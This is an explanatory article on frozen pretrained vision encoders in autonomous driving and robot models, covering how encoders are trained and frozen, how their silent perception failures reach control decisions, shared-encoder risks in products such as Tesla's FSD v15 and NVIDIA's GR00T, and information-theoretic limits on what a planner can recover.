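# Frozen pretrained vision encoders in autonomous driving and robotics, and how their silent failures reach control decisions

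## What a vision encoder does, and what it means to freeze one

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers, called an embedding, which later parts of a system use in place of the image. Builders of driving and robot systems often take an encoder already trained on internet images, often together with text, instead of training one from scratch. They then train a second part, called the policy or, in a vehicle, the planner, to turn embeddings into actions such as steering, braking or grasping. The encoder is frozen if its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stay fixed while the policy trains. All the visual information that reaches the policy then passes through a network that its makers usually built for other uses.

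### From camera frame to action

The encoder is usually a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the design. One of its models, ViT-Large with 16-pixel patches, has 307 million weights. Suppose the software shrinks a frame from a car's front camera to 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers at three colour values per pixel. The encoder cuts the frame into square patches. An image of height H and width W with patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches, here 14 × 14 = 196. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector of 1,024. The encoder adds a position embedding to each vector, because the transformer otherwise has no information about where a patch came from, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. The vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information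 among all the vectors and a small network processes every vector separately. The output is 196 patch tokens, one per region of the image, and the class token, which serves as a summary of the whole.

The patch tokens contain 200,704 numbers, a third more than went in. When a detail goes missing inside the encoder, the cause is therefore more likely to be its training than a lack of room. Some detail is lost before the encoder starts, because small objects disappear when the software shrinks the frame. Larger inputs help, but they give the system more tokens to process. The 400-million-parameter model in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) produces 256 tokens from a 224-pixel image and 729 from a 384-pixel one.

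Policies differ in how they use the encoder's output. A vision-language model (VLM) joins a vision encoder to a language model and answers in text; a vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output robot motions or a vehicle's path. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open VLA for robot arms. A 224 × 224 image goes through two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and the model joins their two vectors for each patch end to end. A two-layer adapter, the projector, maps the result into the input space of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, so that patches enter in the same way as words. Llama 2 also receives the written instruction. It outputs seven tokens, one for each dimension of the arm's next movement. Each token stands for one of 256 bins that divide that dimension's usual range in the training data. The loop runs about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics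 card.

Policies can be far smaller. In *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) kept only the class token of a frozen encoder, which is 384 numbers per frame. They reduced it to 128 numbers, added 128 more for the robot's joint positions and velocities, and fed both to a small network. The network has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs changes in joint angle.

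Compressing a frame into one vector can make a policy less successful. In one test in *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of encoders for robot manipulation, the policy received the average of all patch tokens instead of the tokens themselves. Success fell in 23 of 24 encoder–task pairs, presumably because an average retains little information about where things are.

Several recent VLAs use a separate network, the action expert, to generate motion. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the expert gets the camera's view only through the VLM's embeddings. If an obstacle is missing from those embeddings, the expert can't account for it unless another sensor detects it.

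### What each kind of pretraining rewards

The best-known way to train a vision encoder is to match images to captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their runs), passes the images through an image encoder and the texts through a text encoder, scales every embedding to length 1, and computes the similarity of every image to every text. Training raises the N scores that belong to true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. The team first tried to predict the exact words of each caption but gave that up as too slow.

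CLIP's training rewards whatever helps the encoder pick the right caption out of 32,768. If no caption mentions whether the gap beside a parked van is 1.8 or 2.2 metres wide, recording that width does almost nothing to reduce the training loss. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *DINOv2* that captions only approximate what an image contains, and that training on them may lose pixel-level information.

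SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaces the contest within a batch by a yes-or-no decision on each pair. The loss for one pair is

log(1 + exp(−z(t·s + b))),

where s is the similarity of image and text, z is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are learned constants. This makes training cheaper, though the encoder still earns its reward by agreeing with text. Matching of this kind remains the default for learning from captions, according to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which proposes an alternative.

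Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 without text, on 142 million curated images. They used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two receive different crops of the same image, and each turns its class token into a probability distribution. Training reduces −Σ p_t log p_s, which pulls the student's distribution p_s towards the teacher's p_t. A second objective hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches. The crop objective encourages the network to learn features that stay the same when the framing changes, and the patch objective encourages it to learn features tied to a location.

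These two aims can conflict. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained the successor, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its image classification improved throughout training, but its segmentation, the labelling of individual regions, got worse after about 200,000 steps. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, computes the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image and penalises the student when these differ from the similarities an earlier checkpoint produced. The finding matters when choosing an encoder for a robot, because an encoder with a better classification score can be worse at recording where things are.

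The third kind of training happens inside a VLM. The image passes through the encoder and adapter, the language model predicts the next word of a text, and the prediction error is used to update the encoder unless it is frozen. This trains the encoder to help predict words, but many words can be predicted without the image. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured the effect in models that have no separate encoder and found that early in training the loss can fall while the image contributes little. *UltraViT* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which a vision encoder trained with a weak text decoder uses capacity on grammar. It proposes using a strong language model, already aligned to images, as a frozen decoder.

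The three kinds overlap in practice. Tschannen and colleagues combined SigLIP's matching with caption prediction, then added a student–teacher objective and hid some image patches during the last fifth of training. A wrong steering angle or a missed grasp does not raise the loss in any of these training methods.

### Degrees of freezing

Training a network means computing an error, working out how much each weight contributed to it (the gradient), and adjusting the weights. A frozen encoder still processes every frame, but its weights are not adjusted. In *JEPA Dots* (2026), for example, a policy uses a large frozen encoder pretrained on video. Of the 310.4 million weights in the encoder and policy together, 304.7 million are frozen, so robot data adjusts fewer than 6 million.

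Full fine-tuning adjusts everything. Between the two lie several compromises, and *OpenVLA* compares their demands for a 7-billion-parameter VLA with a single SigLIP encoder.

| Option | What trains | Weights trained (millions) | Training memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 7,188.1 | 163.3 |
| Frozen vision | Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760.4 | 156.2 |
| Last layer only | Last layer of the language model, token embeddings | 465.1 | 51.4 |
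| "Sandwich" | Vision encoder, token embeddings, last layer | 914.2 | 64.0 |
| Low-rank adapters, rank 32 | Small added matrices in every linear layer | 97.6 | 59.7 |

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep each original weight matrix W fixed and train a correction BA, so the layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a layer with 1,024 × 1,024 weights (about a million), a rank-32 correction has 65,536 weights. The correction changes the layer's output, so an encoder with trained adapters inside it is not frozen in the sense used here.

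"Frozen" can also refer to parts of a model other than the vision encoder. In the Freeze-FT baseline from *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), the language model is frozen while the vision encoder trains. A milder option than freezing the encoder is to let it change slowly. The fine-tuned policies in *HIVE-Bench* use a learning rate for the encoder that is one tenth of the rate for the action part.

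Some VLA builders instead block gradients from the action expert. A new expert starts with random weights, and its early errors can damage what the pretrained VLM already does well. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) therefore proposes a stop-gradient between the two, and requires the VLM to also learn to predict actions directly, as tokens in its language output. *FineART* (2026) defines the stop-gradient operator as sg(x) = x with a derivative of zero, so values pass forward unchanged but no gradient passes back. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, follows the same scheme and keeps the token losses. Blocking the expert's gradients does not freeze the VLM, because the token losses still update its weights.

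### Why builders freeze

The simplest reason to freeze an encoder is to save memory and time in training. Xiao and colleagues saved considerable amounts of both by not tracing gradients through the encoder, which made large vision models practical in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error over millions of steps. Siméoni and colleagues argue that freezing also helps when the model is in use, because one pass through one frozen encoder can serve several tasks at once, which suits hardware with little computing power to spare. Freezing saves little when training a large VLA, because the encoder is a small share of the whole model. As the table shows, it cuts memory by only 7 of 163 gigabytes.

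Robot data is also scarce. *OpenVLA* puts the largest robot manipulation datasets at 100,000 to 1 million examples, compared with CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control* (Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) used 25 to 100 demonstrations per task in three of its four simulated domains. With so little data, every frozen pretrained encoder tested beat one trained from scratch along with the policy.

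Another reason to freeze an encoder is to preserve its general knowledge. An encoder trained on one kitchen or one test track may overfit to that place, and Xiao and colleagues froze theirs partly to prevent this. Freezing also keeps embeddings stable for other components that depend on them. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) freezes its encoder for this reason. It uses a separate model to predict future embeddings, and those predictions would be wrong if the encoder changed.

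According to the same work, freezing an encoder is a gamble that it already records everything the action needs, such as the precise location of each object. Researchers disagree about how often it does. In one comparison, from *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing the encoder cut average success from 97.0 to 77.2 percent.

### Failure without a warning

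An encoder can fail silently, meaning that it makes an error but produces a normal-looking embedding and gives no warning to the components that use it. By contrast, when a camera stops working, frames stop arriving, and software can detect the gap and raise a fault.

A vision encoder can fail silently because its output has the same form whatever the image shows. Given a street, a mud-covered lens or a uniformly black frame, the example encoder returns 196 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each. A normalisation step rescales the output, and CLIP and SigLIP also set the length of the whole-image embedding to 1, so its length cannot indicate a problem. None of the numbers is reserved for flagging an unusable image, and training gave the encoder no reason to develop such a signal. In CLIP's training batches, for example, every image has a correct caption. An odd input may still leave statistical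 traces in the embedding. A runtime monitor, which watches the system in operation and raises an alarm when it may be failing, can search for these traces, but developers have to add it.

One of two recurring patterns of silent failure is erroneous agreement, in which two images that differ in a way that matters receive nearly the same embedding. For example, a road worker may hold a paddle that reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. Images of the two sides differ in only a few pixels, and one caption would fit both. If their embeddings nearly coincide, the planner has little basis for braking in one case and continuing in the other. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar failure in a robot arm trained to pick up a blue box 4.5 centimetres wide. When they placed a 6-centimetre blue box beside it, success dropped to about 50 percent, as if the arm were choosing at random. They suspect the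 cause was the single wrist camera, because a large box far away looks like a small one close by. If so, the image lacked the information needed to tell the boxes apart and the encoder did not cause the failure, a possibility to rule out in any such case.

Embedding drift is the reverse, where the embedding moves because of a change that should not alter the right action. For example, when low sun throws tree shadows across a dry, empty lane, the embedding can shift towards those of cluttered roads and cause the car to brake unnecessarily. Similarly, after someone moves a lamp in a workshop, a robot arm that had been grasping reliably can close its gripper beside the part.

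Training an encoder to ignore irrelevant changes in an image can also make it produce similar embeddings for images that a policy needs to tell apart. Encoder training often includes random changes of colour and brightness, to make embeddings insensitive to lighting, and random crops, to make them insensitive to framing. Parisi and colleagues tested these separately on an encoder called MoCo. Training with colour changes alone gave clearly worse control in three of four domains, while crops alone did best on average. Their explanation is that recognising an object requires ignoring its pose and viewpoint, but a policy needs that information to act.

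### Finding the fault

A wrong action does not show which part of the system failed. Researchers often test whether a given fact can be read from embeddings by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the embeddings as input. If a probe cannot recover the needed information from the model's activations, the failure is perceptual. If the probe can recover it but the model still answers wrongly, the failure is cognitive, and a better encoder may not help.

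An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a system was trained on. With a frozen encoder, an input can be out of distribution for the encoder's training data, the planner's, or both. For example, snow-covered streets may be common in the internet photographs that trained the encoder but absent from the drives that trained the planner. A vehicle's operational design domain is the range of roads, weather and speeds in which its driving system is meant to work.

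An open-loop test scores outputs on recorded images. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the camera records next, so small errors can build up. In *OpenVLA*, storing the model's weights at 8-bit precision left open-loop accuracy about the same, but closed-loop success on the robot fell from 71.3 to 58.1 percent. Its developers attribute the drop to slower responses.

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several parts the designer assumed were independent. If lane keeping, obstacle detection and a backup check all take their input from one frozen encoder, a single bad embedding can cause errors in all three in the same frame.

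## Which vehicles and robots reuse pretrained encoders

Developers of robot models usually publish which encoder they started from and what they did to it, but car makers publish less. In the table, "retrained" means that training on robot data changed the encoder's weights after the original pretraining.

| System | Developer | Pretrained part that handles images | Treatment during robot or driving training |
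|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Stanford, Berkeley and others | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Retrained |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | SigLIP, inside the PaliGemma VLM | Retrained |
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | SigLIP, inside the SmolVLM-2 VLM | Frozen |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA | Eagle VLM | Frozen |
| GR00T N1.6 | NVIDIA | Cosmos-2B VLM variant | Partly frozen: top four VLM layers retrained |
| GR00T N1.7 | NVIDIA | Cosmos-Reason2-2B VLM | Users can freeze the encoder with a training switch |
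| FSD v15 | Tesla | Universal Vision Encoder | Undisclosed |

### Robots

*OpenVLA* uses a paired SigLIP–DINOv2 encoder with about 600 million weights, taken from Prismatic-7B, an existing VLM. In early trials, a policy built on Prismatic succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than one built on LLaVA, another VLM. The team attributes the gain to the paired encoders' better spatial reasoning. Earlier work on VLMs had found that freezing the vision encoder usually gives better results, but the team found retraining it crucial for robot control. The team suspects that the pretrained encoder captured too little fine spatial detail, so it trained the encoder along with the rest of the model on 970,000 robot demonstrations, as *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a later robustness study, also notes.

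A weakness in the public SigLIP or DINOv2 may have disappeared or worsened in OpenVLA. Outsiders can't look up which scenes were scarce in pretraining, because the training data for both encoders aren't public, although the weights are.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA. OpenVLA receives one image, from an external camera viewing the arm. OpenVLA-OFT can also use wrist cameras, and it passes all the images through the same SigLIP–DINOv2 encoder. In one variant, the written instruction also adjusts the visual features inside both halves of the encoder, so the same image can produce different patch tokens under different instructions. Testing that variant's encoder on images alone would miss part of its behaviour.

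The robotics company Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, a Google VLM whose vision encoder is SigLIP, and trained the whole VLM further on robot data. The company's later knowledge-insulation method also trains the VLM. Hugging Face built SmolVLA on a VLM that also uses SigLIP, but kept the VLM frozen while training the action expert.

NVIDIA has changed its approach between versions of GR00T, its family of models for humanoid and other robots. In *GR00T N1.5*, the Eagle vision-language model encodes the camera images and the instruction, and its weights stay frozen during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining here means training the complete robot model, starting with an Eagle already trained on images and text. A separate transformer, which NVIDIA calls a flow-matching action transformer in its *GR00T N1.5 3B* model card, generates the robot's next actions. It starts from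 noise and removes it in steps, using Eagle's embeddings and the robot's state.

For N1.6, NVIDIA switched to an internal variant of its Cosmos-2B VLM, which accepts images in their native proportions without padding. It also removed four transformer layers between the VLM and the action part, and instead unfroze the top four layers of the VLM during pretraining. The vision encoder probably stayed frozen, since images enter a VLM at the bottom.

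According to NVIDIA, N1.7 has 3 billion parameters and a new backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a model card from July 2026, lists Eagle as the previous backbone, used in N1.6, but the N1.6 page lists Cosmos-2B. According to the card, the new backbone's architecture is based on Qwen3-VL, a VLM from Alibaba. If a user's copy of what appears to be NVIDIA's main N1.7 card is accurate, the model's first stage is a vision transformer that uses Google's SigLIP 2 encoder design.

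Whoever adapts N1.7 to a new robot can decide whether to freeze its encoder. In *GR00T-N1.7-V2-PickOrange*, wsagi froze the vision encoder while adapting the model to a small arm that puts three oranges on a plate. In Jetson AI Lab's tutorial *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, users download the backbone separately from the GR00T files. That would be consistent with NVIDIA leaving the backbone unchanged, though software can also load the original weights and then overwrite them. With open models, anyone can check whether the encoder's weights in the robot model match the published originals, as they would if the developer froze the encoder.

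### Driving models built on general VLMs

Waymo's EMMA, a 2024 research model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini, takes camera images and text as input. Waymo did not present EMMA as the software in its robotaxis. NVIDIA's open driving model, Alpamayo, uses a backbone from the Cosmos Reason family, as does GR00T N1.7.

Researchers can know which backbone a driving model uses without knowing whether training on driving data changed its encoder. They can check this for Alpamayo, which NVIDIA has released, by comparing its encoder weights with the original's, but they can't do so for a model built on Gemini.

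### Tesla's shared encoder

On 21 November 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to a first group of customers. The release notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list an upgraded vision encoder shared between FSD, the driverless taxi service Robotaxi and Optimus, a humanoid robot in development. Tesla trained the encoder on "millions of internet videos" to improve generalisation and data efficiency. The notes don't describe the training objective, so it is unclear whether the encoder learned from captions, from predicting later frames or in some other way. They also don't specify whether its weights stayed fixed while the driving model trained.

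In the notes, Tesla credits the encoder with improving the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times, but it has not given the numbers behind that figure, as techAU and UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* both point out. A critical intervention is presumably one in which the driver takes over to prevent a crash, but Tesla does not define the term in the notes. A 25-fold improvement could mean going from one intervention per 1,000 miles to one per 25,000, or from one per 100,000 miles to one per 2.5 million.

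The encoder also may not account for the whole gain, because Tesla says it upgraded every part of the driving network at the same time. Musk had said that v15 would have roughly ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Isolating the encoder's contribution would require a test that changed only the encoder.

Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* examined Tesla's earlier claim that FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. The claim relied on a mismatched comparison between FSD crashes severe enough to set off airbags and a federal crash rate that includes far milder ones.

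In October 2025 Tesla described training its driving system end to end, rather than freezing part of it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, wrote that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. In such a system, training on a steering error adjusts the weights that process camera pixels as well as those that choose the path.

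Elluswamy (2026) gave an example of why this matters in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. When birds stand on the road, the car has to detect how their legs move to predict whether they are about to cross. He thinks building a separate chicken-leg detector would be too complicated. If the encoder is trained to reduce driving errors, it can learn to record leg movements because they help the car drive. A frozen encoder must already have learned to record them from internet video.

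An encoder shared between cars and robots is not necessarily frozen. Tesla may have trained one on video and then fixed its weights, or trained one on cars and robots together, so that errors in either adjusted the same weights. It may also have started each product from the same encoder and let the copies diverge. Elluswamy said in the February talk that Tesla trains its driving network on common data from all its robots, which suggests joint training. On the day of the v15 release, Musk wrote that fine-tuning should be part of primary training and that at Tesla it already was. Neither remark is specifically about the v15 encoder.

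### The on-screen view

Musk calls the shared part the Universal Vision Encoder. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026), its features go to a driving model with 3 billion parameters and to a separate model of roughly 1 billion parameters that draws Reality View, a moving picture of the car and its surroundings as if filmed from overhead. The second model is a diffusion model that adds noise to the previous picture, then removes the noise with guidance from recent encoder features to produce the current picture. The encoder runs 18 times a second. The view comes in batches of eight images at 36 images a second, so each batch covers 0.22 seconds, or four encoder runs.

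Reality View replaced a plainer display that drew the vehicles and lane lines the software had detected. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) considers this a loss because the new picture is generated and some owners can no longer tell which objects the car has detected. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor* infers that, because the two models are separate, the car may have detected an object that never appears on the screen.

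The opposite error is more dangerous. If the encoder misses a fallen branch, the driving model receives features of a clear road, with nothing to make it slow down. The display model receives the same features and will probably draw asphalt where the branch lies, because its training rewards plausible pictures. A driver who checks the screen would then see a clear road that matches the car's behavior, but the match is little evidence that the road is clear, because both models rely on the same encoder.

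Drivers may well use the screen this way. TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* describes the feature's main aim as confidence that the car is seeing the world correctly. It also gives the delay as about one second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. In the same release, Tesla relaxed its monitoring of driver attention in the higher-speed driving profiles.

### One blind spot in many products

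Engineers often make a system safer by adding a second component to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose a planner and a separate obstacle check each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. If half of each one's misses arise in an encoder they share, both miss about one obstacle in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. A standard approximation in reliability engineering is

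P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²,

where p is the probability that one component fails and β is the fraction of its failures that come from the shared cause. With p at one in 1,000, even a β of 1 percent makes joint failures about 11 times as frequent as they would be with full independence.

OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera helps when something blocks the outside camera's view, because the fault is then in only one image. It helps less when the encoder misreads an object from every angle, since both images go through the same weights. OpenVLA's two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, give some protection against this second problem because they were trained differently, so one may record what the other loses. But the model merges their outputs without comparing them, so it doesn't flag disagreements between them.

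Sensors that bypass the image encoder also lower β. Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Tesla relies on cameras, and Elluswamy defends this choice by arguing that cameras already capture enough information and the remaining problem is to extract it. If so, much depends on the encoder, because extraction starts there.

When several products share an encoder, a fault in it can affect all of them. Tesla lists chains among the objects that v15 detects better. If the encoder still confused a chain across a driveway with its shadow, every car with the update would have that fault from the day of installation, whereas different human drivers overlook different chains. Every Robotaxi would have the fault too, since techAU reports that Tesla says it is giving customers the same software its taxis run.

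Whether Optimus would have the same fault depends on how Tesla trained the encoder. If every product uses one set of weights, the robot has the fault too. If Tesla trained separate copies, further training may have removed the fault from one product and left it in another. Optimus may also be able to process larger images, because Musk says it will get Tesla's faster AI5 computer while the cars stay on AI4 (Teslarati, *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*, 2026). But it has less data of its own for correcting an inherited fault. Musk told investors in October 2026 that Optimus, unlike the cars, has no large fleet to collect training data (Hu, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, 2026).

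Reusing an encoder also spreads its blind spots between companies. NVIDIA promotes its open models as a way for developers to skip resource-intensive pretraining, according to The Robot Report. Developers train the same GR00T model further for many robot bodies, and NVIDIA's *GR00T H N1.7* extends GR00T to research on surgical and ultrasound robots, though not to use on patients. SigLIP is in OpenVLA, π0 and SmolVLA, which come from three separate groups. A factory that bought robots from several makers to avoid depending on one supplier could still find the same encoder in all of them, with identical blind spots if the makers froze it.

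When products share an encoder, a fault found in one is a warning about the others. Tesla had been running v15 in its Robotaxis for months before customers received it, according to techAU, so faults could have appeared there first. One repair can also reach every product. But a new encoder changes the embeddings, so developers have to retest every policy that learned from the old ones and perhaps retrain it. Somebody also has to notice the fault first, which is difficult when the encoder fails silently.

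To measure how often an encoder loses important information, researchers need images whose contents they already know and a way to check whether the embedding still records those contents. Architecture diagrams and release notes don't include this error rate. Tesla's intervention rate wouldn't measure it either, even with the missing numbers filled in, because it would leave out encoder errors that did no harm because the road was empty and include bad decisions that the planner made from good embeddings. A robot's success rate also mixes encoder and policy errors.

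## Theory: what a policy cannot recover once the encoder has lost it

A policy that works from embeddings has no access to the images behind them. Write S for the scene in front of a car, X for the camera image, Z for the embedding and A for the action. Each depends only on the one before it:

S → X → Z → A.

For any chain of this kind, a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, holds that

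I(S; A) ≤ I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X).

The mutual information I(S; Z) between a scene S and its embedding Z is the number of bits by which knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the scene. Nothing computed from the embedding alone can hold more information about the scene than the embedding does. This limit also applies to a planner with ten times as many weights and to a runtime monitor that reads only the embedding.

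The inequality applies to both frozen and retrained encoders, but only training that updates the encoder can raise I(S; Z). The inequality also assumes that information about the scene reaches the action only through Z. A radar, a map or a memory of earlier frames provides another route.

### The lowest possible error

To turn lost information into a rate of mistakes, take two equally likely types of scene, such as a clear lane and a lane with a fallen branch. Each type covers many images and therefore many embeddings. Let P₀(z) and P₁(z) be the probabilities of embedding z under the two types. The total variation distance between them,

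d = ½ Σ |P₀(z) − P₁(z)|,

is 0 if both types produce the same embeddings equally often, and 1 if they have no embedding in common. The best rule anyone could train on top picks, for each embedding, the type that produces it more often. It is wrong whenever the scene was of the other type, which happens with probability ½ Σ min(P₀(z), P₁(z)). This sum equals

(1 − d)/2,

the form in which lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University state the result. With d = 0, the best rule does no better than a coin. With d = 0.9, it errs in 5 percent of cases.

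Fallen branches are much rarer than clear lanes, so a version of the bound that doesn't assume the two are equally likely is more useful. Notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison prove that the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1 − d. With d = 0.9, a planner that brakes needlessly on 2 percent of clear lanes must miss at least 8 percent of the branches. Adjusting its threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, but the sum can't fall below 10 percent.

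The bound also applies to several frames together, with d computed from their joint distribution. Suppose a branch leaves a trace in one embedding out of ten, and a clear lane never produces that trace. For a single frame, d is 0.1 and the lowest error is 45 percent. Over ten independent frames, d rises to 0.65 and the lowest error falls to 17 percent. If the branch never leaves a trace, d stays at 0 however many frames the planner collects. Successive frames of one scene are far from independent, so extra frames help less than they do in this calculation.

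### A pedestrian in glare

Suppose a low sun washes out part of the image, and the encoder gives the same embedding to an empty road and to a road with a pedestrian in the glare. Of every 1,000 times this embedding occurs, a pedestrian is there once. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Needless braking costs 1 and a collision costs 500. For simplicity, braking always prevents the collision and driving on always causes it. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, driving on has an expected cost of 500p and braking has an expected cost of 1 − p. Braking is cheaper when

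500p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/501, or about 0.2 percent.

Given the embedding, the probability p of a pedestrian is 0.1 percent, so the expected loss is 0.5 for driving on and 0.999 for braking. The planner drives on every time, 99.9 percent confident that the road is empty. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the planner is right, yet the planner hits every pedestrian, and an alarm for low confidence would not go off.

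If the designers raise the penalty for a collision to 5,000, the threshold drops to 0.02 percent and the planner brakes whenever this embedding occurs. It then avoids hitting the pedestrian but also makes 999 needless stops, because it still can't tell the two cases apart.

A second sensor can separate scenes with a pedestrian from scenes without one. If it gives a radar return that is 50 times likelier with a pedestrian present, then by Bayes' rule the odds of a pedestrian rise from 1/999 to 50/999, a probability of about 4.8 percent. Driving on then has an expected loss of about 24, against 0.95 for braking, so the planner brakes. Even a signal twice as likely with a pedestrian present would have been enough, since it raises the probability just over the threshold for braking.

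If the radar responds to half of the pedestrians and to 1 percent of empty roads, the expected loss over 1,000 occurrences is about 10 from needless stops and 250 from collisions, compared with 500 without the radar. A second check that reads the same embedding doesn't reduce the loss, because its output is equally likely whether or not a pedestrian is present, so p stays at 0.1 percent.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022), motivated partly by the debate over camera-only driving, derives an upper bound on how well any policy can perform with a given sensor. For a single decision, the bound depends on how much information the sensor gives about the world and on the best average reward a robot could get without it. Suppose two cases are equally likely, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. Without the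 sensor, it averages 0.5. If the sensor supplies half a bit of information, the mutual-information version of the bound limits the average to about 0.89, whatever the policy's size or training.

A frozen encoder can be treated as part of the sensor, because training the policy changes neither the camera nor the encoder. The ceiling on average success then applies to the embedding, but it is very loose in cases like the glare. Driving on without looking is right 999 times in 1,000, so the ceiling is at least 99.9 percent even if the embedding contains no information about the pedestrian. A planner can therefore have an excellent average score and still miss every pedestrian in such cases.

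### Lost, or only hard to read

Two different images rarely get exactly the same embedding. The encoder outputs thousands of numbers, and a pedestrian in glare will usually shift some of them a little. Strictly speaking, the information then survives, but whether a planner can use it depends on how large that shift is compared with other shifts in the embedding.

Suppose a pedestrian's presence shifts the embedding by a distance δ in one direction, and ordinary variation in light, weather and background spreads embeddings along that direction in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If scenes with and without the pedestrian are equally likely, the minimum error in telling them apart from that direction alone is Φ(−δ/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This minimum error is 2.3 percent when δ is 4σ, 31 percent when δ equals σ, and 48 percent when δ is 0.1σ. Erroneous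 agreement is therefore a matter of degree, and embedding drift makes it worse by increasing σ.

The planner also has to respond sharply to small changes in the embedding. If two embeddings are 0.01 apart, and the first requires no braking while the second requires full braking, the planner's output must go from 0 to 1 over that distance. A tree shadow that moves the first embedding equally far in the same direction would then also trigger full braking.

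Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of how much information a particular reader can extract. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle reveals the sender's plans but is useless to anyone without the computing power to decrypt it. They define usable information relative to a set V of permitted predictors:

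I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing X can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Similarly, an encoder can make object categories easier to read than they were in the pixels, but it can also make other facts harder to read.

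A linear probe measures only the information that a linear predictor can use. Suppose two numbers in an embedding are each +1 or −1, and a gap is wide enough for the car exactly when their signs agree. No linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right, but a small network with one hidden layer can get all four. So when a linear probe fails, the embedding may still contain the information in a form that the planner can use.

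More flexible predictors need more data, though. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample, and their bound grows with the complexity of the predictors and usually shrinks as the sample grows. If a robot has only 50 demonstrations to learn from, its policy may not be able to learn to extract a fact that requires a large network.

Pooling, which reduces the patch tokens to one vector, can destroy information. Since the pooled vector is a function of the tokens, it can't hold more information about the scene than they do, and it usually holds less. An average over 196 tokens stays the same if two tokens are swapped, and a change in one token moves the average by only 1/196 of that change. Some information about position survives because the transformer mixes it into the tokens before they are averaged.

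### What captions leave out

Training on captions can lead an encoder to discard facts that people don't write down. Gal (2021) made this argument in *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, a post for his Oxford research group. People caption photos of their dogs "I took a picture of my dog" wherever the dog is in the frame. CLIP's training pulls the embeddings of these photos towards that caption's embedding, and therefore towards each other, so the encoder learns to ignore the dog's position. Gal calls this a soft invariance, one that comes from the data rather than the network's architecture.

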